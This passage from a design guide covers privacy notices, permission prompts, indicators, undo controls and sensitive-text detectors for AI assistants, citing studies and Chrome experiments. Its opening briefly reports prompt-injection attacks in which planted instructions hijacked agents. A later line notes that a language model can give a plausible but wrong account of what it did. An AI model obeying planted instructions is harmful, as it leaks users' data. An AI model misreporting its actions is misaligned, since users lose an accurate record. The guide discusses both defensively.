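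Other runs contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. The researchers could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action, and the system would have asked about all 29, partly because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. A simpler rule that asked only about high-severity actions would have asked about just 9 of the attacks, and would have needed 1,087 prompts in the ordinary runs. Nobody answered the prompts in these runs either. If users refused dangerous requests as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, they would have stopped about four of the 29 attacks.

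Users' expectations about a data flow affect how well they can judge it. Wu and colleagues' participants agreed to share data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and refused 62.5% of the time when they correctly saw that it didn't. A prompt therefore works better for a flow that will look odd to the user. If a flow looks normal but is wrong, most users will approve it, so the designer has to prevent it another way.

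These judgments apply to individual events, not to categories of action. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) point out that a conventional filter can give the same "unsafe" label to writing a temporary file and deleting a user's home folder. They trained a model to decide whether an agent should carry out, ask about or refuse each action, given the task, the earlier steps and the user's preferences. They also measured needless questions separately from missed ones, because a system can easily reduce one by increasing the other. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model tested for comparison, asked about only 3.7% of the actions it should simply have carried out, but went ahead with more than 57% of those it should have asked about.

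### What a question is worth

The four factors don't show how much risk justifies an interruption. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, treated this as a decision under uncertainty. His program, LookOut, read a user's emails and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing when the probability was low, filled in an appointment when it was high and asked when it was in between. Asking is usually less harmful than doing something unwanted, but less helpful than doing something wanted without asking. Asking is therefore best between two probability thresholds, which depend on the situation. For example, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else.

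The same reasoning gives a rule for disclosures. Let p be the chance that the user doesn't want a flow, and L the loss if an unwanted flow happens. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user catches an unwanted flow with probability d, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L. Asking therefore reduces the expected loss by p × d × L.

Asking also has two costs. One is the interruption, c. The other arises when the user refuses something they would have wanted. If they wrongly refuse a wanted flow with probability f and lose a benefit B each time, this costs (1 − p) × f × B on average. The agent should ask, instead of going ahead, only if

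p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

Suppose that 2% of a certain kind of disclosure is unwanted, each unwanted disclosure costs the user $50, each interruption costs $0.10, and users never refuse a disclosure they want. Three values of d come from experiments. The highest is from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants whom the agent asked every time refused about 60% of the actions that their task did not call for. The two lower values are how often Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, overall and after 50 or more prompts.

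| Chance of catching an unwanted flow (d) | Saved by asking | Net of the interruption | Asking is the best choice when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $0.60 | +$0.50 | 0.3% and 20% |
| 0.136 | $0.136 | +$0.036 | 1.5% and 10% |
| 0.05 | $0.05 | −$0.05 | 4% and 9% |

The request is identical in each row, but it is worth making only when the user is attentive rather than tired, with the break-even point at d = 0.1. At d = 0.05, the loss would have to exceed $100 for asking to be worthwhile. If users also wrongly refused 1% of the disclosures they wanted, each worth $5 to them, asking would cost another $0.049, which is more than the margin in the middle row.

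The last column shows Horvitz's other threshold, the risk above which refusing is better than asking. The calculation again uses $5 as the value of a wanted disclosure and assumes no wrong refusals. An agent with an attentive user should ask across a wide range of risk. With a tired user, it should almost always decide for itself, going ahead when the risk is below 4% and refusing when it is above 9%.

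A flow can be unsafe even when asking the user about it isn't worthwhile. In the example, the user still loses an average of $1 each time the agent goes ahead. Halving the share of unwanted flows, perhaps by sending less information, would save $0.50. This is as much as the best prompt in the table saves, and it works however tired the user is.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't account for the way each prompt can lower d for later prompts. If each prompt reduced attention as much as each warning did in Vance and colleagues' app store experiment, and attention didn't recover, one extra prompt at d = 0.136 would cost the user about four cents over the next 15 similar prompts, wiping out its gain of 3.6 cents. Felt and colleagues compare attention to a shared resource that can be overused. A team that adds a prompt gets all of its benefit, but the resulting loss of attention also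 affects other teams' prompts.

The burden of an interruption isn't fixed either. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measures the burden on a user's attention as one point per question, plus up to one more if the question is hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. When people compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, 75% of their judgments about which took more effort agreed with this measure, excluding ties. The researchers then limited agents to between one and three questions per customer-service task. This cut the measured burden by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of the task score they earned without a limit. The customers were simulated, and the limit applied to clarifying questions, not to confirmations that the service required. Still, a limit makes a designer compare possible questions with one another, which the rule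 doesn't do.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue that models like Horvitz's cover single decisions, whereas an agent's early mistake can spoil everything after it. Their model places checks during a task to minimise the expected time to finish it correctly. In an experiment with 48 people, these checks cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. An early check can therefore be worth more than the loss it prevents at that step. But the model assumes that users can find a mistake, correct it and redo the work. Redoing a step doesn't take back disclosed information, so the check has to come before the disclosure.

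The numbers in the rule are also hard to estimate. An agent that misunderstands who will read a calendar entry will also underestimate the chance that Ana objects to it. Some losses can't sensibly be given a number, such as Robb's when a stranger came to his house at night. Others fall on people who never see the prompt, such as a friend whose messages are in Ana's inbox. And where the law requires consent, the designer has to ask for it regardless of the calculation. The rule is most useful for routine disclosures with modest losses, which account for most of the prompts that a designer might remove.

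### Ten events from one day

The table applies the procedure to a day when Ana's assistant handles her trip and her clinic appointment. The ratings are judgments, and another designer might change some of them.

| Event | Sensitivity | Recipient | Can Ana undo it? | Would she expect it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches all her files for the clinic's letter | High | Assistant's maker | Partly | No | **Prevent:** she picks the letter |
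| Reads her calendar to find a free day | Medium | Assistant's maker | Partly | Yes | **Record** |
| Listens while she dictates a message | Medium | Assistant's maker | Partly | Yes | **Indicator** while the microphone is on |
| Adds her name and date of birth to a fare search | Medium | Travel site | No | No | **Prevent:** send only dates and cities |
| Pays for the flight and sends her passport number | High | Airline | No | Mostly | **Ask** once, about both |
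| Tells the hotel when she will arrive | Low | Hotel | No | Yes | **Record** |
| Sends her patient number to move the appointment | High | Clinic | No | Yes | **Indicator** |
| Gives the appointment as the reason for moving a meeting | High | Colleagues | No | No | **Prevent:** leave out the reason |
| Saves to memory that she visits the clinic every three months | High | Assistant's maker | Yes | Perhaps not | **Indicator** with a way to delete it |
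| Answers an email, apparently from the hotel, requesting a photo of her passport | High | Uncertain | No | No | **Ask**, or refuse |

Ana would see two prompts, although she can't undo six of the ten events. Sorting by sensitivity alone would add a prompt for the patient number, even though the clinic issued it and she asked the assistant to contact the clinic. The passport number is harder to decide. The airline needs it, but people withhold passport details so often that Ana may well want to choose whether to share it. She has to approve the price anyway, so the assistant can show the price and the passport number on one screen.

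The calendar entry and the email carry the most risk, and they need different responses. Ana's colleagues don't need to know why the meeting is moving, so the assistant can omit the reason without asking her. The email might be genuine, and Ana may know whether the hotel needs a photo. But if the assistant can't confirm who sent it, the risk of fraud could easily be high enough that refusing is better than asking. In that case, the assistant should decline and tell her why. Ana can still send the photo herself after calling the hotel.

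## Choosing the form and timing of a notice

After choosing which of Ana's data events deserve a notice, a designer must decide how and when she will see it. The same sentence, "Your patient number went to the clinic", can interrupt her while she is typing, appear in a status line for a few seconds, or arrive by email on Friday.

Schaub, Balebako and colleagues (2015) found that users ignored most privacy notices, which were neither usable nor useful. Their paper, *A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices*, classifies the options for a notice by timing, channel (the device or medium that carries it), modality (the sense it addresses) and control (how it connects to a choice).

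### Timing, channel, modality and control

Schaub (2019) lists six options for timing. The table applies them to Ana's assistant.

| Timing | Example | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| At setup | When Ana connects her mailbox, she learns that the assistant will also read what friends wrote | Any assistant, for facts that stay true for months |
| Just in time | The assistant names the airline before sending it her passport number | Text, because she is already looking at the conversation |
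| Context-dependent | The assistant offers to show a clinic message instead of reading it aloud when guests are present | Voice, because the people in earshot change |
| Periodic | A weekly list shows who received her data | Background work, which she doesn't watch |
| Persistent | An icon stays on while the microphone is on | Voice, because listening lasts long enough to notice |
| On demand | Ana asks, "What did you send the hotel?" | Any assistant, but only for users who think to ask |

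The last option is easier with an assistant than with most software because Ana can ask in her own words. The assistant should answer from the log of its actions, because a language model can produce a plausible but wrong account of what it did.

The primary channel is the device or app the user is already using. It suits a text assistant, which can put a notice next to the message it concerns. A speaker without a screen may need a secondary channel, such as the user's phone, for anything longer than a sentence. A background agent may also need one, because its user is looking at something else. Schaub and colleagues suggested sending periodic notices by text message or email to users who had agreed to them, according to Campus Technology's *Approach to Privacy Policies Needs a Makeover* (2016). But a message in a secondary channel is easy to ignore. Users interact with less than 1% of notifications,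 according to Google's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome*. The message can also reveal sensitive information, as when "Kidney clinic appointment moved" appears on Ana's phone in a meeting. Only a public channel, such as a light that everyone in the room can see, reaches a visitor whose voice the assistant is recording.

Written notices suit most events because people can skim and return to them. Speech is slower, and other people can hear it, so a voice assistant might use a short sound for routine events and save speech for questions. A vibration is private and reaches someone whose phone is in their pocket, but it can't explain much. A notice can also be machine-readable, so that another program can receive and display it. For example, an airline's booking tool could provide a machine-readable notice of how long it keeps passport numbers, and the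 assistant could show it to the user when it's relevant.

The control attached to a notice can be blocking, non-blocking or decoupled. A blocking control, such as a permission prompt, stops the task until the user responds. This is a nuisance in a text conversation, but it can hold up a background agent for hours if the user is away. A non-blocking control lets the task continue, for example with a "Remove" button under a line of text or a spoken "Don't save that". A decoupled control is separate from the notice, usually in a settings menu. *Designing Meaningful Privacy Choice Experiences for Users* (Feng, Yao and Sadeh, 2021) criticizes privacy choices for often being hard to find, reduced to yes or no, or manipulative.

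A privacy notice can lose its effect if the user has to wait even briefly to act on it. *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) cites an experiment in which a 15-second delay between a simple notice and the related choice was enough to cancel the notice's effect. A user who has to search for the setting after reading a notice may take longer than that.

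### Chrome's quiet permission prompts

The largest experiments on replacing a blocking prompt with a quieter one come from Google's Chrome browser. Websites can ask for permission to send notifications, short messages that appear even after the user has left the site. These requests were 74% of the permission prompts in Chrome in March 2020, but users granted only 10% of them on desktop computers and 21% on Android phones. On Android, the prompt blocked the page until the user dealt with it.

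*Shhh...be quiet!* (Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, 2021) describes a Chrome notification permission request designed so that people could overlook it. On desktop computers, it appeared as an animated, crossed-out bell in the address bar, and on Android as a small bar that didn't cover the page. Chrome treated the request as blocked unless the user opened the notice and chose to allow notifications.

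In a trial in September 2019, the team gave quiet designs to random samples of people using a test version of Chrome, without first picking out those likely to refuse. Grants fell by 79% to 98%, depending on the design. Many people who would have said yes to the ordinary prompt evidently missed the quiet one or didn't bother to open it. The team therefore limited the quiet prompt to three situations:

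- The user had turned it on in Chrome's settings.
- The user had refused three notification requests in a row, on any sites, within 28 days.
- The site was on a list of those whose requests people refused most. To be listed, a site needed at least 1,000 prompts in 28 days and a refusal rate above 49% among people who answered yes or no. That rate also had to be in the top 5% of sites.

Chrome still showed the ordinary prompt to 30% of visitors to listed sites, so that a site could get off the list if people started accepting its requests.

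The main experiment ran for ten days in March 2020 with more than 40 million users. Half could see the quiet prompt in these situations, and the other half saw only ordinary prompts. The table gives the average rates per user.

| User's response | Android, ordinary only | Android, with quiet prompts | Desktop, ordinary only | Desktop, with quiet prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 20.1% | 19.1% | 10% | 9.8% |
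| Refused | 56.1% | 38.5% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Ignored | 4% | 20% | 39.6% | 44.4% |

On Android, refusals fell by almost a third, mostly because more users ignored the request instead. These users didn't have to make a decision and still got the result they would have chosen.

The small fall in grants understates the loss to people who wanted notifications, because the averages include the many users who still saw only ordinary prompts. The loss also looks larger when averaged over websites instead of users. On Android, the average site's grant rate fell from 29.8% to 27.1%, a loss of about one grant in eleven. Bilogrevic and colleagues had no feedback from users, so they couldn't tell how many wanted notifications but missed the bar.

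### Predicting refusals on the device

The first triggers reached few people. The list of sites covered only 1–3% of notification requests, and the rule about three refusals applied to 14% of desktop users. In *Don't Interrupt Me*, Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024) replaced that rule with a machine-learning model that runs on the user's device and predicts whether they will grant a request for notifications or location.

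The model uses the user's responses to permission prompts over the past 28 days, the number of prompts they have seen, the type of permission, the type of device, and whether they clicked or typed just before the request. Chrome uses the model only for people who have seen at least four ordinary prompts in those 28 days. Even for them, Chrome shows some ordinary prompts that the model would have quieted, to collect new training data. These safeguards matter because someone who never sees an ordinary prompt has little chance to show that their preferences have changed.

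The researchers examined more than 20 million requests on desktop computers in June 2023. The model determined how to display 43% of notification requests and 24% of location requests, and it quieted most of them. Users granted only about 1% of the quieted requests, which the researchers report as 99% precision. But a request that the user would have granted but never saw also counts as correctly quieted. The researchers designed the model for an error rate of up to 5% on ordinary prompts, and they say the lower rate probably reflects how easily people miss the quiet version.

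The team surveyed 13,109 people from 156 countries roughly five seconds after a quiet prompt appeared. The prompt was now a labelled button, or chip, on the left of the address bar. For the sites that people refused most, Chrome showed only a small icon. Each participant answered one of two short surveys. In the first, 84% rated the quieting as at least moderately helpful, and 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about it. Across both surveys, 51% had not noticed the prompt. This encouraged the researchers, who wanted people to be able to ignore the prompt.

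The other answers are less encouraging. A quarter of those asked said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request that Chrome had just blocked. Only 40% picked a useful first step for doing so, and 32% said they wouldn't know what to do. Among people who saw the labelled chip, about a third said they were at least moderately likely to allow the request but couldn't pick a useful step. Some of them might have found the way by trial and error, and people don't always do what they say they will. Only about 1% of those invited took the survey, so its percentages may not represent all Chrome users. Still, 25% said they were likely to allow the request and only 1% did, which suggests that Chrome blocked some requests people wanted to allow and that the precision figure doesn't reflect this.

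People who felt uneasy most often said they wanted more control. The label "Notifications blocked" made the decision sound final, so the team planned to change it to "Use notifications?". The model also tended to quiet requests that people had good reason to accept, such as those from messaging sites, because its data covered the user's habits but not the site.

Quiet prompts suit an assistant's optional requests. If Ana overlooks an offer to remember her seat preference, the assistant can treat her silence as a no and she loses very little. A quiet prompt doesn't suit a request to share her passport number, which her booking requires. If she overlooks it, either the assistant assumes she refused and her booking stalls without her knowing, or it assumes she agreed and discloses the number without her approval.

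### The 2026 redesign

Google has since moved towards a lighter notification prompt for everyone on Android. *Lighter notification prompts on Android* (Agarwal and Sartori, 2026) announced the change in July for Chrome 155. That version was gradually reaching users by 1 October, according to *Google begins gradual Chrome 155 rollout on desktop and Android* (Cubbins, 2026). The new prompt has "Allow" and "Manage" buttons, leaves the page usable and disappears after a while. If the user doesn't respond, Chrome doesn't record a grant or a refusal. Once a site has asked, the user can turn on its notifications later from Chrome's site controls.

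That second way in should help the people in Harbach's survey who wanted to allow a request but didn't know how, if they find it. Agarwal and Sartori say that people understand the new prompt about as well as the old one, with much less friction. They don't give grant rates, which would be useful because grants fell so far in 2019, when the quiet designs weren't limited to people likely to refuse. The loss may be smaller this time, because the new prompt asks a question and has a visible "Allow" button.

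More prominent permission requests seem to raise approval rates. *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem* (Elbitar, Khodayari et al., 2025) compared how websites explain their permission requests with how Chrome users respond. Overlays that appeared before or alongside the prompt were associated with 41% higher grant rates. Sites that use overlays may also have better reasons for asking, which could explain part of the difference. Still, a designer who judges a notice by its approval rate will be drawn to more prominent designs, whether or not they help users decide well.

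### Indicators that people miss

An indicator avoids the interruption but only helps people who see it. In *Somebody's Watching Me?*, Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015) tested the small light that comes on when a laptop's camera is recording. They told 98 participants that the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. The camera recorded the participants for ten seconds at a random moment while they read, wrote an essay, played a game or watched a video. It recorded them again while they filled in a paper test at the laptop.

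When the researchers asked afterwards whether anything unexpected had happened during the computer task, 28% of participants mentioned the light or the camera. When participants chose from a list of possible events, 45% said the light had come on. For the paper test, the figures were 0% and 5%. The recordings supported these answers, as 49% of participants looked at the camera during the computer task and 4% during the paper test. Everyone who looked during the computer task did so within four seconds, most of them immediately. This suggests that people notice an indicator because it changes, not because it stays on. An icon that appears when an agent starts work and looks the same for the next half hour therefore gives the user only one good chance to notice it.

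The researchers then showed 44 people a much more noticeable signal, a see-through red camera symbol that filled the screen, blinked three times, then shrank into a corner and kept blinking. Another 37 had only the light. Choosing from a list again, 93% of the first group said they had seen the symbol during the computer task, while 41% of the second group said they had seen the light. During the paper test, the figures were 59% and 5%. The symbol differed from the light in size, colour and movement, so the experiment can't show which of these helped most. A slowly blinking light had made no clear difference in a pilot test.

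People noticed the symbol far more often than the light, but they didn't understand it any better. During the computer task, 25% of those who had the symbol reported that the camera was recording, compared with 38% of those who had the light, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants remembered only red arrows or shapes. A text assistant can avoid this problem by using words, such as "Sending your passport number to the airline".

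Participants saw the red symbol only twice. If it filled Ana's screen at every tool call, she would probably get used to it, and it would interrupt her almost as much as a prompt. A smaller indicator would interrupt her less, but when she is doing something else while her agent works, her situation is like the paper test, where one person in twenty noticed the light. An indicator is therefore a poor safeguard for an event she would want to stop. It suits events she can miss with little harm, such as sending her patient number to the clinic. Portnoff and colleagues suggest adding a sound for people who are away from the screen, though they won't hear it if they have muted their computer or left their headphones plugged in.

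### Periodic summaries

People who miss individual events may still respond to a total. Almuhimedi and colleagues followed 23 Android users for 22 days. In the first week, the researchers only recorded how often apps accessed certain data. In the second week, participants could use AppOps, a tool for restricting each app's permissions. For the last eight days, participants also received one report a day about their location, contacts, calendar or call log.

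Each report showed how many apps had accessed that kind of data and how many times. It listed three of the apps, chosen at random so that they wouldn't all be obvious ones such as maps. Participants could open AppOps directly, see a count for every app, or continue sharing as before.

Participants had already had AppOps for a week when they received the reports, but 95% of them then reassessed their permissions, and 58% restricted some of them further. Access to settings alone had not led them to review everything they would later want to change. An assistant that relies on a privacy page may have the same problem.

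But the study was small and had no group that continued without reports, so some participants might have changed more settings anyway. Eight days is too short to show whether people would still read the reports after several months. The researchers also designed the reports to encourage people to restrict access. They highlighted the button that opened the settings and worded the third option, "Keep sharing my location", to emphasise what the user would lose. The results show that such a report can prompt action, but not that participants would have chosen every restriction after careful thought.

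Counts are also less useful for an assistant than for a phone app. Learning that an app read your location thousands of times is surprising, whereas an assistant may cause the most harm through a single disclosure. A weekly report for Ana should group events by recipient and list unusual ones first, for example "Your colleagues: the reason for your appointment" before "The airline: your passport number". It could also link to a summary of what the assistant remembers about her.

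By the time a user reads a report, her data has already been shared. A report is most useful when the access will happen again, because she can stop it next time. For a single disclosure, it can only help her deal with the consequences.

### Waiting for a pause and grouping notices

A notice that can wait should arrive when the user has finished something. Bilogrevic and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bailey and Konstan found that interrupting people during a task, rather than between tasks, caused up to 106% more annoyance and twice as many errors. In another, people dealt with phone notifications faster and more often when these arrived between tasks. Software can learn to find such moments. Okoshi and colleagues timed notifications using people's physical activity as well as their phone activity, which reduced perceived workload by 71.8% compared with systems that used only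 phone activity.

An assistant can often time a notice with less guesswork, because a conversation has visible pauses. In a text conversation, it can show the notice with its answer instead of while the user is typing. A voice assistant can wait until the user has finished speaking and heard the reply. A background agent can hold routine notices until the user next opens it. Chrome has tested a simple rule of this kind, which let a site request notifications or location only after the user had interacted with the page (Venkat, 2026, *Chrome for Android tests gesture-only permission prompts to block notification popups*). Agarwal and Sartori advise shops to offer delivery updates right after the customer places an order, when the reason for asking is obvious.

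Once notices can wait, the designer can also group them. The location reports combined many separate accesses into one message a day. They provide some evidence that people will act on a grouped notice, but Almuhimedi and colleagues didn't compare them with separate messages. The timing experiments dealt with single interruptions, so they support moving a notice to a better moment more directly than combining several. Grouping may fail if users don't know when the next notice will come. Some people who turned off email alerts in Iqbal and Horvitz's study checked their email more often, so a summary at the end of each errand may work better than one that arrives unpredictably.

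Grouping is safest for events that have already happened and need no decision. At the end of Ana's errand, the assistant can send one message listing the calendar search, the arrival time it gave the hotel and the patient number it sent the clinic. Questions are harder to combine. Suppose one screen asks Ana to confirm the flight price and her passport number, and also asks whether to send the hotel a photo of her passport. With an "Approve all" button, she could approve the suspicious photo request along with the two ordinary ones. She should be able to answer the photo question separately, even if she sees all three together.

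### A short line, the details and an undo

Users don't need every detail in the notice. Meta's *Privacy Transparency White Paper* cites an estimate that the average person would need 40 minutes a day to read the privacy policies of the services they use. It describes layered policies, which put a short version before the details, as one way companies have tried to make notices easier to use. The location reports were layered too, with a short message, a fuller list on request and a direct route to the settings.

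For an assistant, the first layer can be one line, such as "Clinic appointment moved to 20 May. Sent: your patient number". Opening it should show the exact message, the recipient and any known limits on what the recipient may do with the data. The first layer has to include anything Ana would object to, because she may never open the second. For example, if a calendar entry lets her colleagues see information about her kidneys, "Calendar updated" would be a bad first line, even if the second layer gave full details.

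If the event is reversible, the line can also include an undo button, which people use when it appears next to the thing that annoys them. Chrome does this for notification permissions. *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications* (Buonomo, Li and Davawala, 2026) describes a button on Android that lets users unsubscribe from a site in one tap. Chrome also withdraws permissions from sites that the user hasn't visited recently, and the user can restore them. Android Authority's *Here's how Chrome is quietly tackling annoying website notification spam* (2026) reports that the unsubscribe button reduced the number of notifications by 30% on supported Pixel phones.

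When an undo works completely, it can be better than asking first. In the previous section's example, 2% of disclosures were unwanted, and each of those cost $50. Suppose that disclosures are fully reversible and that users notice and undo 20% of the unwanted ones in time. The undo then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.2 × $50 = $0.20 per disclosure, with almost no interruption. That is more than a prompt saved with users like Anthropic's testers ($0.036), but less than a prompt saved with attentive users ($0.50).

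The undo button saves less when undoing repairs only part of the damage. If undoing recovers a tenth of the loss, perhaps because most of Ana's colleagues have already read the calendar entry, the button saves two cents. If undoing can't repair any of the damage, the button saves nothing, even if every user notices it.

| Event | What a control can do afterwards | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
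| The assistant saves a fact to memory | Delete it before the assistant reuses it | Take back anything it has already sent |
| The hotel's tool gains access to Ana's calendar | Stop further access | Remove what the tool has copied |
| A calendar entry names her clinic | Remove the reason from the entry | Make her colleagues forget it |
| The assistant emails a photo of her passport | Ask the recipient to delete it | Make sure they do |

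Acting first and offering an undo suits only the first event. For the others, the designer has to prevent the disclosure, get permission beforehand or accept the risk. The button for the hotel's tool should read "Stop future access", not "Undo".

An assistant can also hold an email for a minute and offer a button to cancel it. The button may say "Undo", but it works only because the email hasn't been sent yet. Ana can use it if she is watching the conversation. If she is at lunch while the agent works, the passport photo goes out after a minute, so the agent has to wait for her answer before sending that message.

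## Warning users before they send sensitive text

A warning about sensitive text has to appear before the user sends the message. The company that runs the assistant receives the message as soon as the user presses Enter, so an undo button can't help. While the message is still a draft, the user can see everything they are about to disclose and can change it by editing a few words. A detector, which is software that searches text for personal information, can point out those words.

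### From draft to sent message

Suppose Ana pastes a letter from her clinic into the chat and asks what her diagnosis means. The assistant needs the diagnosis, but not her name, date of birth or patient number. A detector can help her remove them in five steps.

1. It scans the draft on her own device, either when she stops typing or when she presses Enter.
2. It highlights each item it finds and labels the type, such as a name or a patient number.
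3. Ana decides whether to keep, delete, replace or generalise each item.
4. The interface sends the edited text and keeps a list on her device of what it replaced.
5. When the reply arrives, the interface puts the original details back, so that Ana can read it easily.

Deleting a detail can leave a sentence that makes no sense, so most tools offer substitutes.

| Option | "Ana, born 4 March 1971" becomes | Works best for | Main drawback |
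|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | "[NAME1], born [DATE1]" | Details the task doesn't need | The assistant loses some context |
| Fake value | "Eva, born 9 June 1968" | Text that has to read naturally | The answer may depend on the false detail |
| General description | "A patient born in 1971" | Details that matter only roughly | The new wording may change the meaning |

The scan has to run on the user's device, because otherwise a company receives the draft before the user has decided whether to send it. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether an ordinary computer could run the scan. Their browser extension for ChatGPT, *Rescriber*, covers all five steps. One version uses Llama 3 8B, a language model small enough to run on a Mac with 16 GB of memory. The other, built for comparison, sends the draft to OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

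On 240 sample texts, an average of 94% of what each version flagged was personal information. The GPT-4o version found 88% of the personal details, and the smaller model found 63%. On a laptop-class chip, the smaller model took about two seconds to show its first result and 3.4 seconds to finish.

Detectors have since become much smaller. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes one with 141 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), less than a fiftieth as many as Llama 3 8B. OpenAI has released another small detector, Privacy Filter, which developers can download and run themselves. But a small detector may also be limited in what it looks for. Hsu and Berlin's looks for 12 types of identifier, such as card numbers and email addresses. It could find Ana's patient number, but it isn't designed to find her name or diagnosis.

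Rescriber scans whenever the user stops typing, so people can fix a draft as they write it. One participant found that it missed sensitive information in a partial message but caught it in the full one. Another was used to typing and pressing Enter without pausing, and regretted having to change that habit. Scanning when the user presses Enter avoids both problems, but it interrupts people who thought they had finished.

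### What a warning changes

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tested a warning of the second kind. They asked ten computer science students to use a copy of ChatGPT to summarise emails, sort customer complaints, search contracts and draft messages. The materials contained invented personal details, which the students were to treat as real. The researchers didn't tell them the study was about privacy.

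The first session used the ordinary interface. In the second, one to four days later, a panel opened beside the chat when a student tried to send any of six types of detail: names, email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, dates of birth and US Social Security numbers. The panel listed each detail and offered to replace it with a placeholder, a fake value or, for addresses and dates of birth, a more general version. Students could also send the message unchanged.

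Without the panel, eight students showed no concern for privacy. One left out a few details early on and then stopped, and another hardly used the chatbot. None replaced any details or opened the privacy settings. With the panel, three students anonymised everything it flagged, five anonymised some of it, and two sent the flagged details unchanged. Four students also began to cut some details themselves before pressing send, usually those that were easy to spot at the top or bottom of a document.

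The students seem to have remembered the technique. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), a second paper on the same study, reports surveys from before and after the sessions. Beforehand, all ten students suggested leaving sensitive information out, but only three mentioned replacing individual details. All ten mentioned replacing details when surveyed at least a week after the second session.

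The study had only ten participants. All of them used the panel second, so practice or a growing suspicion about the study's purpose could explain part of the change. The panel also recognised every planted detail that belonged to its six types, which a real detector wouldn't. But convenience mattered to some students. One said he normally wouldn't anonymise anything, but that the panel made it easier to click and replace everything.

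A larger experiment separated the effect of letting people edit a transcript from the effect of helping them edit it. Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, had a chatbot interview 188 people in the United States about using AI in job interviews. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. After the interview, 66 people submitted their transcript unchanged, and 62 could edit it freely first. The other 60 could also edit freely, and a language model highlighted personal details and suggested replacing them with placeholders or more general wording.

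The group with suggestions removed 41.2% of the personal details in their transcripts. In the free-editing group, the number of details rose by 2.6%, and many participants improved their answers instead of removing details. The researchers classified 24 edits in this group: seven added new content, seven corrected typing or formatting, three changed an answer, and seven hid or removed something. The suggestions didn't make the interviews noticeably less useful, as the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how relevant, clear and specific the answers were.

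The two editing groups felt about equally in control of their privacy, even though one removed two-fifths of its personal details and the other added a few. Average ratings were 4.08 out of 5 with suggestions and 3.92 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment supports suggested edits more than it supports warnings before sending. Participants reviewed the transcript once, at the end, which takes less attention than checking every message. By then the chatbot had already received their answers, and the detector also ran on OpenAI's models. Each suggestion both pointed out a detail and offered a one-click replacement, so the results can't show which mattered more. The quarter of participants who had revealed the most personal details removed an average of 36% of them, compared with 62% for the quarter who had revealed the fewest. The interview topic was only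 moderately sensitive, and people might edit differently after discussing an illness or a debt.

### When the detector finds nothing

Any detector will miss some sensitive details, and users who have one may stop looking for them themselves. In their study, Hadi Nezhad and colleagues deliberately made the panel ignore health and financial information. Only one student looked for details the panel would miss and removed them. Four others noticed missed details, such as a bank account number or an insurance ID, or said there might be some, but did nothing about them.

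The panel included a note that its list might be incomplete. Two students said they liked the note, but both were among the four who left the remaining details unchanged. People can evidently understand and appreciate a general disclaimer without acting on it.

Users also have trouble judging how much a detector misses. Twelve ChatGPT users who already had privacy concerns tried both versions of Rescriber. In attempts that led to a satisfactory answer, they removed or generalised an average of 8.0 details with the GPT-4o version and 4.1 with the smaller model, but their ratings of how well the two versions protected them didn't differ significantly. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real difference in opinion, but the result makes sense because an unmarked detail looks the same as harmless text. One participant who noticed a missed detail said Rescriber immediately lost all credibility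 with him.

An interface can make this worse by announcing that it found nothing. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that checks each exchange with ChatGPT or Claude after the chatbot replies. The extension sends the text to a second language model, by default one from a different company, to check for 14 kinds of problem, including invented facts, flattery and mishandled private information. A label under the reply then gives the number of issues or reads "No issues detected". Some participants took "No issues detected" to mean that the reply was accurate or safe, though it meant only that the second model hadn't found any of the 14 problems.

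The researchers recruited 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks. The extension ran invisibly in the first week and showed its warnings in the second, when it flagged 43.9% of replies. Of the warnings they rated, participants marked 67.2% as helpful, and 44 of the 45 said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. But they didn't act very differently. After a flagged reply, they asked for a source, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot 10.8% of the time when they could see the warning and 8.7% when they couldn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

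These results provide little evidence about privacy warnings in particular. Participants rated only 18 of them and found eight helpful. Everyone had the invisible week first, and there was no comparison group. The researchers also paid people extra for rating warnings, so ordinary users might notice fewer of them. The warning design also wouldn't suit typed secrets, because the chatbot's maker already has the text by the time the warning appears, and the check may give it to a second company.

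Safety Nudges increased awareness but left users to work out what to do next, whereas the panel and the interview tool in the other two studies put a replacement next to each flagged detail. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that this explains the results, but Elangovan and colleagues also suggest connecting each warning to a concrete next step.

### Settings that appear with the warning

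The students' panel also had shortcuts to two settings copied from ChatGPT, one for whether the company could train models on their conversations and one for memory. Both settings were also available from the profile icon in the first session, but nobody opened them. When the panel displayed them, eight students noticed them and five used at least one. Four opted out of training and two turned off memory, with one student doing both.

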